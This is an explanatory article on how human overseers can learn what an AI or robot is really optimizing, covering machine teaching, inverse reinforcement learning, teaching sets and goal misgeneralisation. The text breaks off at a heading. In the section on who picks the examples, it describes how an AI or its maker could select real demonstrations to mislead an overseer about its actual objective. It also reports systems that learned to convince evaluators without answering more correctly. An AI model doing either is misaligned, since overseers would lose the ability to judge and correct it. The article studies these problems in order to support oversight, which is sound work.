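# Teaching human overseers what an AI is actually optimizing

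## What does it mean to teach someone what an AI is actually optimizing?

Teaching someone an AI's objective means showing them examples of its behaviour, chosen so that they can work out what the behaviour promotes and predict what the AI will do in situations they have not seen. The learner is an overseer, someone who has to decide whether to trust, correct or stop an AI. Overseers usually have little evidence. An engineer certifying a delivery robot, for example, watches it on a few routes and then has to vouch for it on all the others. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) lists this engineer among the people who need to predict what robots will do, along with a robot vacuum owner who has to decide how much of the floor to tidy first.

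An AI's actual objective is what its behaviour promotes, and its intended objective is what the overseer or designer wants it to promote. The AI is misaligned if the two differ in a way that changes what it does in some situation. An AI may not have one fixed objective, but most of the theory assumes that it does. Most of that theory, and most of the user studies, come from research on robots and simple simulated worlds, and the work on language models needs separate treatment.

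### Why a good record is not enough

An overseer who judges an AI only by its results so far can miss a wrong objective, because a wrong objective can produce good results for a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that sat in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, anyone counting the coins it collected would have found nothing wrong. The report calls this failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system has drawn the wrong general lesson from its training data.

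*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if both make the same behaviour optimal in every training situation. More data of the same kind then cannot distinguish between them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports this pattern in simulated agents, which performed well on levels where the true goal and a proxy agreed. On levels where they differed, some agents scored badly on the true goal and well on the proxy, so they had kept their skill but were applying it to the proxy.

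Designers can also reward a stand-in for what they want, which the safety report calls goal misspecification. In another of its examples, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The record of the evaluators' verdicts is therefore suspect, since the verdicts would have become more favorable even though the answers were no more accurate.

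In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that when AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions to test, and reviewing outputs misses errors. They expect an overseer to keep in mind the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions, among other things, but their main complaint is that people cannot do this with present interfaces. That is a reason to look for a compact way to convey at least the goals. Training history may also help. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with known behaviour to predict what agents will do in unfamiliar settings, though an overseer who did not build the system may have only the behaviour to go on.

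### Terms, and a muddy map

A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions. In most of the studies it is a weighted sum. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation, and its weight is the number saying how much that aspect counts for or against. Take a robot that carries parcels across a square grid, with two features, steps taken and muddy cells crossed:

reward = −1 × (steps taken) − 3 × (muddy cells crossed)

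A policy is the robot's rule for picking an action in each state, which here means at each cell of the grid. Someone who knows the weights and the map can find the best policy by planning, which means comparing routes and choosing the one with the highest score. A demonstration is an example of the robot acting in one situation. It includes the map as well as the route, because a viewer learns little from a detour without seeing the mud it avoids. Lee, Admoni and Simmons use these terms in much the same way in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and test people on the same kind of delivery robot. The penalties of 3 for mud and 1 per step come from their 2022 paper.

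Now suppose that the robot's owner wanted the penalty for crossing a muddy cell to be 7. There are fifteen maps. On each, the direct route crosses one muddy cell, and a detour around the mud takes *d* extra steps, where *d* is 2 on the first map, 4 on the next, and so on up to 30. (*d* is always even because any two routes between the same cells on a square grid differ by an even number of steps.) The robot's penalty is 3 for crossing the mud and 1 for each extra step, so it detours only if *d* is below 3. With the owner's intended penalty, it should detour whenever *d* is below 7.

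| Extra steps for the detour | What the robot does | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | detours | detour |
| 4 | crosses the mud | detour |
| 6 | crosses the mud | detour |
| 8, 10, … 30 (twelve maps) | crosses the mud | cross the mud |

### The person as the learner

Someone who watches the robot's routes and infers the weights is doing inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well under it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), describes the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell recognised, is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed for that reason.

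Engineers mostly use the method to let a machine learn from a person. A human expert drives or handles a tool, and an algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains what the expert did. People reason about each other in a similar way. In an example from Lee and colleagues' 2021 paper, a manager sees a new worker arrive on time every day, infers that the worker values punctuality, and expects the worker to be on time for other work events. This takes two steps, inferring values from behaviour and using them to predict new behaviour, and a learner can fail at either one.

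*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) swaps the roles, so that a person infers the machine's objective. The paper describes a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn and brakes sharply to slip in behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car's objective puts safety well above speed will expect the braking, while another may be frightened by it. A rough sense of the trade-off is enough, without stating any weights, if it lets the passenger predict the car's behavior correctly.

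Some situations are much more useful than others for acquiring that sense. On an empty highway, the car keeps its lane and drives at the speed limit no matter how its objective balances efficiency against distance from other cars, so a viewer could watch hours of footage without learning what the balance is. If the car speeds up and cuts in front of another car, the viewer learns a good deal about the balance in a few seconds.

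Both groups simplify the problem by assuming that the person already knows which features count and lacks only the weights. In the muddy example, the overseer knows that steps and mud both matter and has to find out how much each one matters. A real overseer may not know that mud is a feature at all.

### Choosing examples as an optimization problem

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples that lead a given learner to a given conclusion, using as few examples or as little effort as possible. Unlike in machine learning, the teacher knows the answer from the start. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a geologist to explain why teaching is still needed. She can sort rocks perfectly well but cannot transfer the skill directly into her students' heads, so she has to pick rocks to show them.

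Write *D* for a set of examples and *L*(*D*) for what the learner believes after seeing it. The general problem is then:

choose *D* to minimize Cost(*D*), subject to Risk(*L*(*D*)) ≤ ε

Cost may be the number of examples or the effort a person needs to take them in. Risk measures how far the learner ends up from the target, and ε is the error the teacher will accept. Zhu and colleagues also state the reverse problem, which fixes a budget for the examples and minimizes risk. The mathematics of teaching sets covers how small the lowest-cost set can be.

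Studies of objectives define "close to the target" differently. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* requires the learner to recover a reward function with the same optimal policy as the true one, and minimizes effort under that condition. Lee and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations and maximize how closely the learner's reconstructed policy matches the robot's. Huang and colleagues maximize the probability that the learner assigns to the true weights. A standard based on behaviour seems better for oversight, because an overseer who thinks the robot's penalty is 10 for steps and 30 for mud has both numbers wrong but will still predict every route correctly.

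The teacher also needs *L*, the learner model, which is an assumption about how the person updates beliefs after each example. Which examples the teacher should show depends on this assumption, as a case from Zhu and colleagues illustrates, with numbers filled in. The target is a line through zero with slope 1. A learner who fits lines by ordinary least squares recovers the slope from a single point on the line, such as (1, 1). A learner who uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero, infers a slope of one half from the same point when the pull has strength 1. The teacher can correct for this by showing the false point (1, 2), from which the second learner infers a slope of 1.

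Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must give the correct answer for each example, from a lying one, who may give any answer. In the ridge case, having to be honest barely limits the teacher, since the true point (10, 10) already brings the learner to a slope of about 0.99. Someone teaching with genuine demonstrations is in the honest teacher's position. They can choose the map, but the robot's policy determines the route, so they can influence what the overseer comes to believe only through which demonstrations they select.

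### Who picks the examples

The teacher could be one of three kinds: the overseer, a tool the overseer has reason to trust, or the AI or the company that made it. These options differ in the information available and the interests involved.

An overseer who picks the situations has the right motives but does not know the target, and so cannot solve the teaching problem as written. The overseer can, however, guess the target and look for cases that would refute the guess. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system for doing this. The user describes a kind of episode through drop-down menus, for example "starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4", and the system returns matching clips of a simulated car. The paper compares this system with HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that ranks clips by the importance of the moments in them and does not let the viewer choose what to see. Thirteen graduate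 students tried to find the event that made a faulty car start aiming at other cars. Between first guess and final answer, the average score of the eight who wrote their own queries rose from 1.0 to 1.88 out of 3, while that of the five who saw the ranked clips fell from 2.0 to 1.4.

Those figures are less lopsided than they look. The HIGHLIGHTS group had better first guesses, and the scoring gave partial credit for naming the right event among several, which the final round did not allow. With so few people, the scores prove little either way. The students' comments are more useful. All five in the HIGHLIGHTS group complained of having no control over the clips, and four said they had trouble confirming or refuting an idea.

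A trusted tool can search far more situations than a person can. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) found that users' trust in a robot became more appropriate after they watched it in the few states where its choice of action matters a great deal than after they watched it act over time. But a tool can choose examples that show the actual objective only if it has access to that objective. This is easy when the reward function is written by hand, but with a learned policy the tool has to estimate which moments matter from the policy itself, so its estimates repeat the AI's mistakes about which moments matter.

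The AI or its maker may know best what the AI is optimizing, but either could mislead the learner. In the 2017 driving study, the car chooses its own examples using the true weights of its objective and a model of the viewer, and the design assumes that the examples are meant to inform. A selector could use the same method to mislead by entering the intended objective in place of the actual one and searching for the real demonstrations that best support it. Zhu and colleagues place teaching on a scale from angelic to adversarial and treat the poisoning of training data as an instance of the same teaching problem. A maker may also mislead unintentionally by assuming that the system promotes what it was supposed to promote.

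Evidence that chosen examples help people does not automatically apply when someone else does the choosing. Most of the user studies test examples picked by someone on the learner's side. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction for explanations of single decisions. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get, but a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may contest it has reason to prefer an explanation that is harmless to the bank. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of such a lender. The lender truthfully tells a woman that she would have got the loan with more income and two more years of work, but leaves out that she would also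 have got it if she were a man.

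## How few examples can convey an objective?

Someone who knows the delivery robot's penalties can teach an overseer what it does on all fifteen muddy maps by showing its routes on just two. The robot takes a detour of 2 extra steps on one map but crosses the mud on the other, where the detour takes 4, so its penalty for a muddy cell must be between 2 and 4 steps. Any penalty in that range leads to the same behaviour on all fifteen maps, so the overseer can predict the other thirteen routes.

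The two maps are a teaching set, a set of examples that leaves the learner with only the right answer. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns used this idea to measure difficulty in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995). Let *C* be the class of hypotheses the learner considers possible. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis *c* in *C* is the size of the smallest set of situations on which no other member of *C* behaves exactly as *c* does. The teaching dimension of *C* is the largest teaching dimension of any hypothesis in it. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a case of the general teaching problem in which cost is the number of examples, and risk is zero if exactly one hypothesis remains and infinite otherwise.

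For the muddy maps, *C* contains sixteen behaviours. A robot that dislikes mud takes detours up to some length and crosses the mud when the detour would be longer. The switch can come before the first map, after the last, or between any two neighbours. Fourteen of the behaviours take two maps to teach, one on each side of the switch. The other two take one map each, since a robot that crosses when *d* is 2 always crosses, and a robot that detours when *d* is 30 always detours. The teaching dimension is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 with a thousand maps.

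A few examples are enough mostly because of what the overseer already believes. An overseer who thought the robot might follow any pattern would have 32,768 patterns to consider. For any pattern and any map, there is another pattern that differs only on that map, so the overseer would need to see all fifteen maps.

### Being taught, asking and watching

An overseer without a teacher can still choose maps and ask what the robot does on each. An efficient way is to choose each map so that the answer halves the remaining possibilities. The robot crosses when *d* is 16, which leaves eight of the sixteen behaviours. It crosses again at 8 and 4 and detours at 2, which leaves one behaviour after four questions.

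Watching whatever comes along is much slower. If the overseer sees one of the fifteen maps at random each day, they have to wait for both *d* = 2 and *d* = 4 to turn up. The first of the pair takes 7.5 days on average and the other takes 15 more, for a total of 22.5. Even if no map came up twice, the average would be nearly 11 days.

A teacher's advantage grows as the answer has to be more precise. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner who must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner who receives random examples needs on the order of 1,000, and one who chooses each example to halve the remaining interval needs about 10. A teacher needs only two examples at any precision, one just below the threshold and one just above it.

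### From a choice to an inequality

With more features, a switching point is no longer enough to describe the objective, but each choice still rules out some weights. Let *s* be the weight on steps and *m* the weight on muddy cells. If the direct route has *n* steps, it scores *ns* + *m*, and the detour scores (*n* + *d*)*s*. A robot that always takes the better-scoring route detours only if *ds* ≥ *m* and crosses only if *m* ≥ *ds*. The two teaching maps therefore give:

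2*s* ≥ *m* (the robot detours when *d* is 2)

*m* ≥ 4*s* (the robot crosses when *d* is 4)

On a graph with *s* along one axis and *m* along the other, each inequality keeps everything on one side of a straight line through the origin. Mathematicians call such a region a half-space. The two half-spaces overlap in a wedge, which contains the robot's own weights, −1 and −3, and also −10 and −30, or −1 and −2.5. All the weights in the wedge make the robot's routes optimal on the fifteen maps, so the wedge is the behavioural equivalence class for those maps. The other thirteen maps give inequalities as well, such as *m* ≥ 6*s*, but these exclude nothing new. (The first two together imply that *s* is zero or negative, and then 4*s* is at least as large as 6*s*.)

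In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) use a general version of this construction, which they take from Ng and Russell's paper of 2000. An action can have consequences many steps later, and chance may play a part, so totals for a single route are not enough. Write μ(*x*, *a*) for the list of feature amounts that the agent can expect to accumulate if it takes action *a* in state *x* and then follows its policy, with later steps counting for less. Write **w** for the list of weights. An agent that picks *a* when it could have picked *b* shows that:

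**w** · (μ(*x*, *a*) − μ(*x*, *b*)) ≥ 0

Each rejected action gives one such inequality. Together, the inequalities from all states define the policy's behavioural equivalence class. A few demonstrations give only some of these inequalities, which define a larger region containing the class. Teaching succeeds when the demonstrations narrow this region to the class itself.

A single demonstration can sometimes convey an objective. Brown and Niekum use a grid with two rows of three cells, in which the trip ends at the top left, the top middle cell is grey and the other cells are white. Starting from the top right, the agent goes around the grey cell, passing through three white cells instead. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the detour makes sense only if grey is at least 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 times as bad as white. This inequality and the condition that white cells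 carry no positive reward define the whole equivalence class. A demonstration from a less useful starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white, so the agent might not care about colour.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Trying every possible set of demonstrations is hopeless for all but the smallest tasks. Brown and Niekum avoid the search by treating each inequality as an item to cover and each demonstration as a set of items. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

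1. Compute the agent's best policy from its true weights, and the expected feature amounts for every state and action.
2. Write down the inequalities for all states, which define the equivalence class.
3. Delete the redundant ones. To test an inequality, set it aside and use linear programming to check whether the others already guarantee it.
4. Run the policy from each possible starting state to produce candidate demonstrations, and list which of the remaining inequalities each candidate reveals.
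5. Pick the candidate that reveals the most inequalities still uncovered, and repeat until none is left.

On the muddy maps, step 3 leaves two inequalities. Only the map with *d* = 2 reveals one of them, and only the map with *d* = 4 reveals the other, so the algorithm returns those two maps, which a sensible teacher would also have picked by hand.

Brown and Niekum describe an earlier method, from Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes's *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012), and test their own against it. The earlier method starts from the same inequalities but measures the learner's remaining uncertainty as the volume of the region that satisfies them. It estimates this volume by sampling random points from the space of weights and counting how many fall inside the region. It then adds whichever demonstration shrinks the volume most.

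Brown and Niekum ran both on twenty random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each example was a single state and the action the agent took there. The learner was an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Policy loss is how much reward, measured with the agent's true weights, the learner loses by planning with the weights it inferred.

| How the examples were chosen | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds to choose |
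|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| At random from the agent's policy | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method uses half as many examples because it stops too soon. In eight dimensions, the region soon becomes so thin that hardly any random points land in it. Once the count reaches zero, further demonstrations can't lower it, so the method stops. Using a hundred times as many points added only about three examples.

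Ties cause a second failure. If a muddy cell cost the robot exactly 4 steps, the robot would sometimes detour and sometimes cross on the map with *d* = 4. Seeing both would give *m* ≥ 4*s* and 4*s* ≥ *m*, so *m* = 4*s*. If there were also a third feature, gravel, and the overseer had seen no evidence about it, the remaining possible weights would form a flat sheet with no volume. The method would then calculate zero uncertainty, although the weight on gravel could be anything. Brown and Niekum found a case of this kind in a small grid, where the method finished without any evidence about how red cells compared with grey ones. They also note that a small volume does not guarantee a small loss, so the user would have to tune the stopping rule for every task.

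In the last row of the table, a learner given about as many random examples as SCOT chose lost very little reward, so the choice of examples hardly mattered for a machine that only has to perform well. It matters considerably more for an overseer, who has to predict actions, because random examples led to one error in ten and SCOT's to fewer than one in a hundred. Still, seventeen examples for a grid of 81 cells is less impressive than two maps out of fifteen. The number of examples grows with the number of features, as Brown and Niekum found on smaller grids, and it depends heavily on removing redundant inequalities. Without that step, SCOT picked 67 examples to reach about the same accuracy.

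### How close to the minimum?

Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. This factor makes sense as a statement about coverage rather than a ratio between numbers of demonstrations, because no algorithm can use fewer than the minimum. Suppose *k* demonstrations are enough to reveal all *N* inequalities. At any stage, at least one of those *k* must reveal at least 1/*k* of the inequalities still missing, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of them missing, and after *k* picks at most 1/e of the *N* inequalities, about 37%, are still missing.

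Stopping there would leave the overseer with wrong predictions, so SCOT continues until it has covered every inequality. The same argument shows that this takes at most about *k* ln *N* picks, the usual logarithmic bound for greedy set cover. If ten demonstrations could reveal 100 inequalities, the first ten greedy picks would reveal at least 63 of them, and the set would be complete by the 47th pick at the latest. In the worst case, the teaching set can be several times larger than necessary. The proof cites two classic papers that together contain both bounds, one on how much a fixed number of picks can cover and one on complete covers. Finding the smallest teaching set is hard in general because even simple teaching problems include set cover, as Zhu and colleagues note, and set cover is NP-hard.

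SCOT also gives a benchmark for learners who ask questions. Brown and Niekum compared three strategies for choosing questions on 100 random grids. Asking about the state where the agent's action was most uncertain ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where a mistaken guess might lose the most reward came close to SCOT, even though only SCOT was given the answer. An overseer who asks good questions may therefore do nearly as well without a teacher, at least in worlds this simple.

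### Teaching that adapts to the learner

A fixed set of demonstrations may cover things the overseer already knows. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), studies a teacher who watches the learner's progress and uses it to pick each demonstration. The paper proves that such a teacher needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to bring the learner within ε of the agent's expected reward, so halving the permitted error adds only a constant number of demonstrations. The proof requires the teacher to know the learner's current weights and exactly how the learner changes them after each example, which nobody knows for a human overseer.

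For a more realistic case, Kamalaruban and colleagues tested a teacher who quizzes the learner only occasionally, then shows the situation where the learner's behaviour differs most from the agent's in reward. In a driving simulator, learners taught this way learned much faster than those shown random demonstrations. In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021) replaced reward with surprise. Their teacher picks the demonstration that is most likely under the agent's policy relative to the learner's current one. They prove that one standard type of learner converges similarly fast without the teacher using its update rule, although the teacher must still know what the learner would currently do. An overseer who thinks the robot's penalty for mud is 7 steps would predict most of the fifteen routes correctly. This teacher would first show the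 map with *d* = 4, where the robot crosses and the overseer is most confident that it will not.

### Learners who know that they are being taught

So far the learner has ignored that a teacher chose the demonstrations. Fewer demonstrations can be enough if the teacher and overseer share an expectation about how the teacher chooses them. Suppose both expect the teacher to show the longest detour the robot is willing to make. The map with *d* = 2 is then enough by itself, because a teacher whose robot also detoured at *d* = 4 would have shown the *d* = 4 map instead.

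Zhu and colleagues describe two measures that formalise such understandings. In preference-based teaching, the teacher and learner share a ranking of the hypotheses, and the teacher only has to rule out those ranked above the target. Here the overseer always assumes the lowest mud penalty that fits the examples, and the preference-based teaching dimension falls from 2 to 1. Recursive teaching derives the order from the class itself by repeatedly removing the hypotheses that are easiest to teach. The robot that never detours is removed first, since the map with *d* = 2 is enough to identify it. Every remaining robot detours on that map, so the map with *d* = 4 is enough to identify the one that detours nowhere else, and so on. Each stage takes at most one map, so the recursive teaching dimension is also 1.

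Both measures depend on an agreed order. Brown and Niekum propose a learner, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), that works out for itself what a good teacher would have shown. An ordinary Bayesian learner scores each candidate reward function *R* by how probable the demonstrated actions would be if *R* were true. BIO-IRL multiplies that score by a second factor:

exp(−λ × gap(*D*, *R*))

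The algorithm finds the gap by running SCOT on *R* and taking as many of the resulting demonstrations as there are in the real set *D*. It then compares how precisely each set identifies the equivalence class of *R*. A large gap means that someone teaching *R* would probably have chosen different demonstrations. λ represents how confident the learner is that the examples come from a teacher, and when λ is zero, the method reduces to the ordinary one.

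In one test, Brown and Niekum used a row of cells in three colours and a single demonstration that fitted several policies. The ordinary learner rated these policies equally. BIO-IRL gave the highest rating to the policy that treated orange and black as equally good and both as better than white. It ruled against the others because a teacher who always preferred black, for example, would have started at the far left and moved all the way to the right. BIO-IRL also learned from fewer demonstrations in a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, across 50 random reward functions.

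The shortcut behind this gain can mislead an overseer if the demonstrations were not selected to teach. These experiments did not measure that risk, because SCOT had selected the demonstrations and the learner's trust was justified. If the map with *d* = 2 had come up by chance, and the robot's penalty for mud were really 7, an overseer using the shortcut would wrongly conclude that the penalty is between 2 and 4. A more naive overseer would correctly conclude only that it is more than 2.

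### Bounds that hold for every class

The theory becomes trivial unless there is some limit on what a teacher and learner may agree on. For example, they could number the maps and the behaviours and let map 5 stand for behaviour 5, whatever the robot does on it. Zhu and colleagues call such arrangements collusion. They would be worthless to an overseer as evidence because they don't depend on the robot's actions.

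One way to exclude these codes is non-clashing teaching. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) defines it as teaching in which any two hypotheses differ on at least one example from their two teaching sets. The longest-detour convention meets this condition because a robot with the higher penalty shows a map on which the other robot would have crossed.

Theorists want to know how such measures relate to the VC dimension, the standard measure of how many random examples are needed to learn a class. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. For the muddy maps it is 1, since no robot in the class crosses at 2 and detours at 4. The ordinary teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. The recursive version is at most a constant times the square of the VC dimension,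 and many researchers suspect that it is at most a constant times the VC dimension itself.

In *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) studied the method behind the squared bound, which builds a teaching set by repeatedly adding the small group of examples that excludes the most hypotheses. They proved limits on how well this can work when the groups are smaller than a certain fraction of the VC dimension, so proving the stronger bound may require considering many examples jointly. For non-clashing teaching, it remains open whether the number of examples needed can ever exceed the VC dimension. Khazaliya and Kuske settled the question for one family of classes, in which each hypothesis is a point in a flat network together with its neighbours. They showed that two examples always suffice for these classes, improving on the previous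 best bound of five. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-complete, so finding the smallest teaching sets can be hard even when a class needs few examples.

An overseer with a long log of behaviour may want to keep only a few entries from which someone could recover all the rest. If the log records which points lie inside an upright rectangle, for example, the overseer can keep just the outermost inside point on each side, at most four in all. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that any class of VC dimension *d* allows this with on the order of *d*² log² *d* examples and a short string of extra bits, no matter how long the log is. The best previous bound that did not depend on the log's length was exponential in *d*. A team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 found the proof.

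This is harder than teaching in one respect, because the examples must come from the log, while a teacher may use any situation. It also demands more of the reader, who must recover the missing entries by taking a weighted vote among many hypotheses, which a computer might do but no human overseer could. The constants in the proof are also enormous, allowing for about two billion examples when *d* is 1, so the proof establishes only how the number of examples grows with *d*.

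### What the small numbers assume

Two maps are enough only if the overseer knows that mud matters. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define a teaching risk for learners who cannot see some of the features. It is the length of the part of the weight list that the learner cannot see, after scaling the whole list to length 1. For the delivery robot, the teaching risk is 3/√10, or 0.95, for an overseer who notices steps but not mud, and 0.32 for one who notices mud but not steps. If a learner matches everything they can see, the reward they lose is at most this risk times the distance between the two policies' feature amounts.

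More demonstrations do not lower the risk, and good behaviour can even be the wrong thing to show. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells, with rewards rising from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. The learner can tell only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and move back and forth between the last two cells, but the learner cannot distinguish this from doing the same at the left end, so the best demonstrations may teach the worst behaviour. Moving between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour would be a safer demonstration, because a learner who copied its mirror image would lose less reward. Someone explaining a real robot cannot change what it does, so they are left with the other remedy Haug and colleagues propose, which is to tell the learner about the missing features.

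The learner must also be able to represent how the features combine. In one of the driving experiments by Kamalaruban and colleagues, the agent preferred a restricted lane unless police were present. A learner that gave each feature a fixed weight could not represent that exception, so it made no progress on it. The adaptive teacher kept choosing the same kind of road because the error was largest there, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations.

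The inequalities also assume that the agent never errs. If the robot crossed at *d* = 4 but mistakenly detoured once on the map with *d* = 8, only weights of zero would satisfy all the inequalities. A learner can allow for errors by treating better routes as merely more likely, but then no single example is conclusive. With the usual formula and a moderate level of noise, one crossing at *d* = 4 multiplies the odds of a penalty of 3 over a penalty of 5 by only 2.7. Raising that factor above 100 takes five crossings on that map.

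Finally, the theory assumes an exact learner, who remembers every example, discards exactly the hypotheses that conflict with it and plans without mistakes. People do these things only roughly. Even an exact learner is only sure to predict correctly in the situations the teacher had in mind. For example, on a new map with three muddy cells on the direct route and a detour of 8 steps, the robot takes the detour because the mud penalties would total 9. An overseer who has settled on a penalty of 2.5 per cell, which fits all fifteen original maps, expects a total of 7.5 and wrongly predicts that the robot will cross the mud.

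## What can examples of behaviour never show?

An overseer could watch the delivery robot on every map it will ever face and still not know its reward function, because many reward functions make the same routes optimal. Most of the differences between these functions never affect what the robot does, but others begin to affect it when the robot's surroundings change or when it gets better at planning.

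### Different rewards, same routes

Adding a constant to every reward, like rescaling the penalties, can leave behaviour unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers agents that collect reward forever. For such agents, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But the delivery robot's trips end, so a bonus of 2 per step would turn its penalty of 1 into a reward of 1, and it would prefer long routes to short ones.

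A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. It always satisfies the inequalities from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Amin and Singh point out that further observations can never rule it out. An overseer can safely ignore it because it predicts nothing.

Another way to reshape a reward is to add a bonus for progress. Each state *s* has a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and moving from *s* to *s*′ adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward, where a one-step delay multiplies a reward by γ. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this never changes which policy is best. Apart from positive linear changes, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without more knowledge of the environment.

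Suppose the robot is 10 steps from a customer's door, there is no discounting, and the potential of a cell is minus its distance from the door. Each step towards the door earns 1 extra and each step away loses 1. Every route to the door earns exactly 10 extra in total, however much it wanders, so the ranking of routes stays the same. But the reward function looks quite different, because a step towards the door now has a reward of 0, a step away has a reward of -2, and the penalty for mud is still 3.

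### When the environment changes

These two reward functions agree on every map with one door, but can disagree if the robot may deliver to either of two doors. Suppose there is no mud, the old door, A, is 10 steps from the robot, and door B is 6 steps from the robot and 8 from A. Going to B takes 4 steps towards A and 2 away from it.

| Reward function | Total for door A | Total for door B | Robot goes to |
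|---|---|---|---|
| Every step costs 1 | −10 | −6 | B |
| Only steps away from A cost, 2 each | 0 | −4 | A |

The theorem does not cover this case because it requires the potential to be zero wherever a trip can end, and the potential at B is −8. An overseer who had seen only maps with one door would have had no evidence about which robot they had.

An ambiguity can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that any source of data leaves a group of reward functions that fit the data equally well. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function in the group leads to the same answer. Most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment they came from, but there may be no guarantee that they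 are enough when the environment changes.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose a robot that steps onto ice slips half the time. A reward of −1 whether or not it slips has the same average as a reward of +9 for slipping and −11 for staying upright, so both produce the same behaviour. If the ice gets slicker and the robot slips nine times out of ten, the averages become −1 and +7, and a robot with the second reward will head for the ice. Different numbers could have made the second average anything. Skalse and colleagues note that a result this strong depends on how they define rewards. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be varied in this way.

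### The agent that ran past the coin

Training can leave a similar ambiguity, and then something other than the reward determines what the agent learns. In the best-known case, the experiment with the moved coin, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained the agent on computer-generated levels of a video game. The obstacles and enemies varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the agent ran past the moved coin, it still dodged the enemies competently. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it.

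Other researchers have since repeated the experiment and looked for patterns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them throughout the level. Predicting which goal an agent will learn is harder when its training fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour mattered more than shape there, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that shape tended to matter more in its mazes. Its agents also kept some of their preference for a first goal after retraining on a second, so two agents with the same current task could differ because of their earlier training.

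Developers can reduce the ambiguity by training on situations where the candidate goals conflict. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* finds such situations automatically, but it assumes that developers can train in them with a reliable reward. Looking inside the agent can also help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The tree already showed that the agent had not learned the general goal, and the agent did get stuck when researchers moved the goal or the lava around it.

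### What new environments can settle

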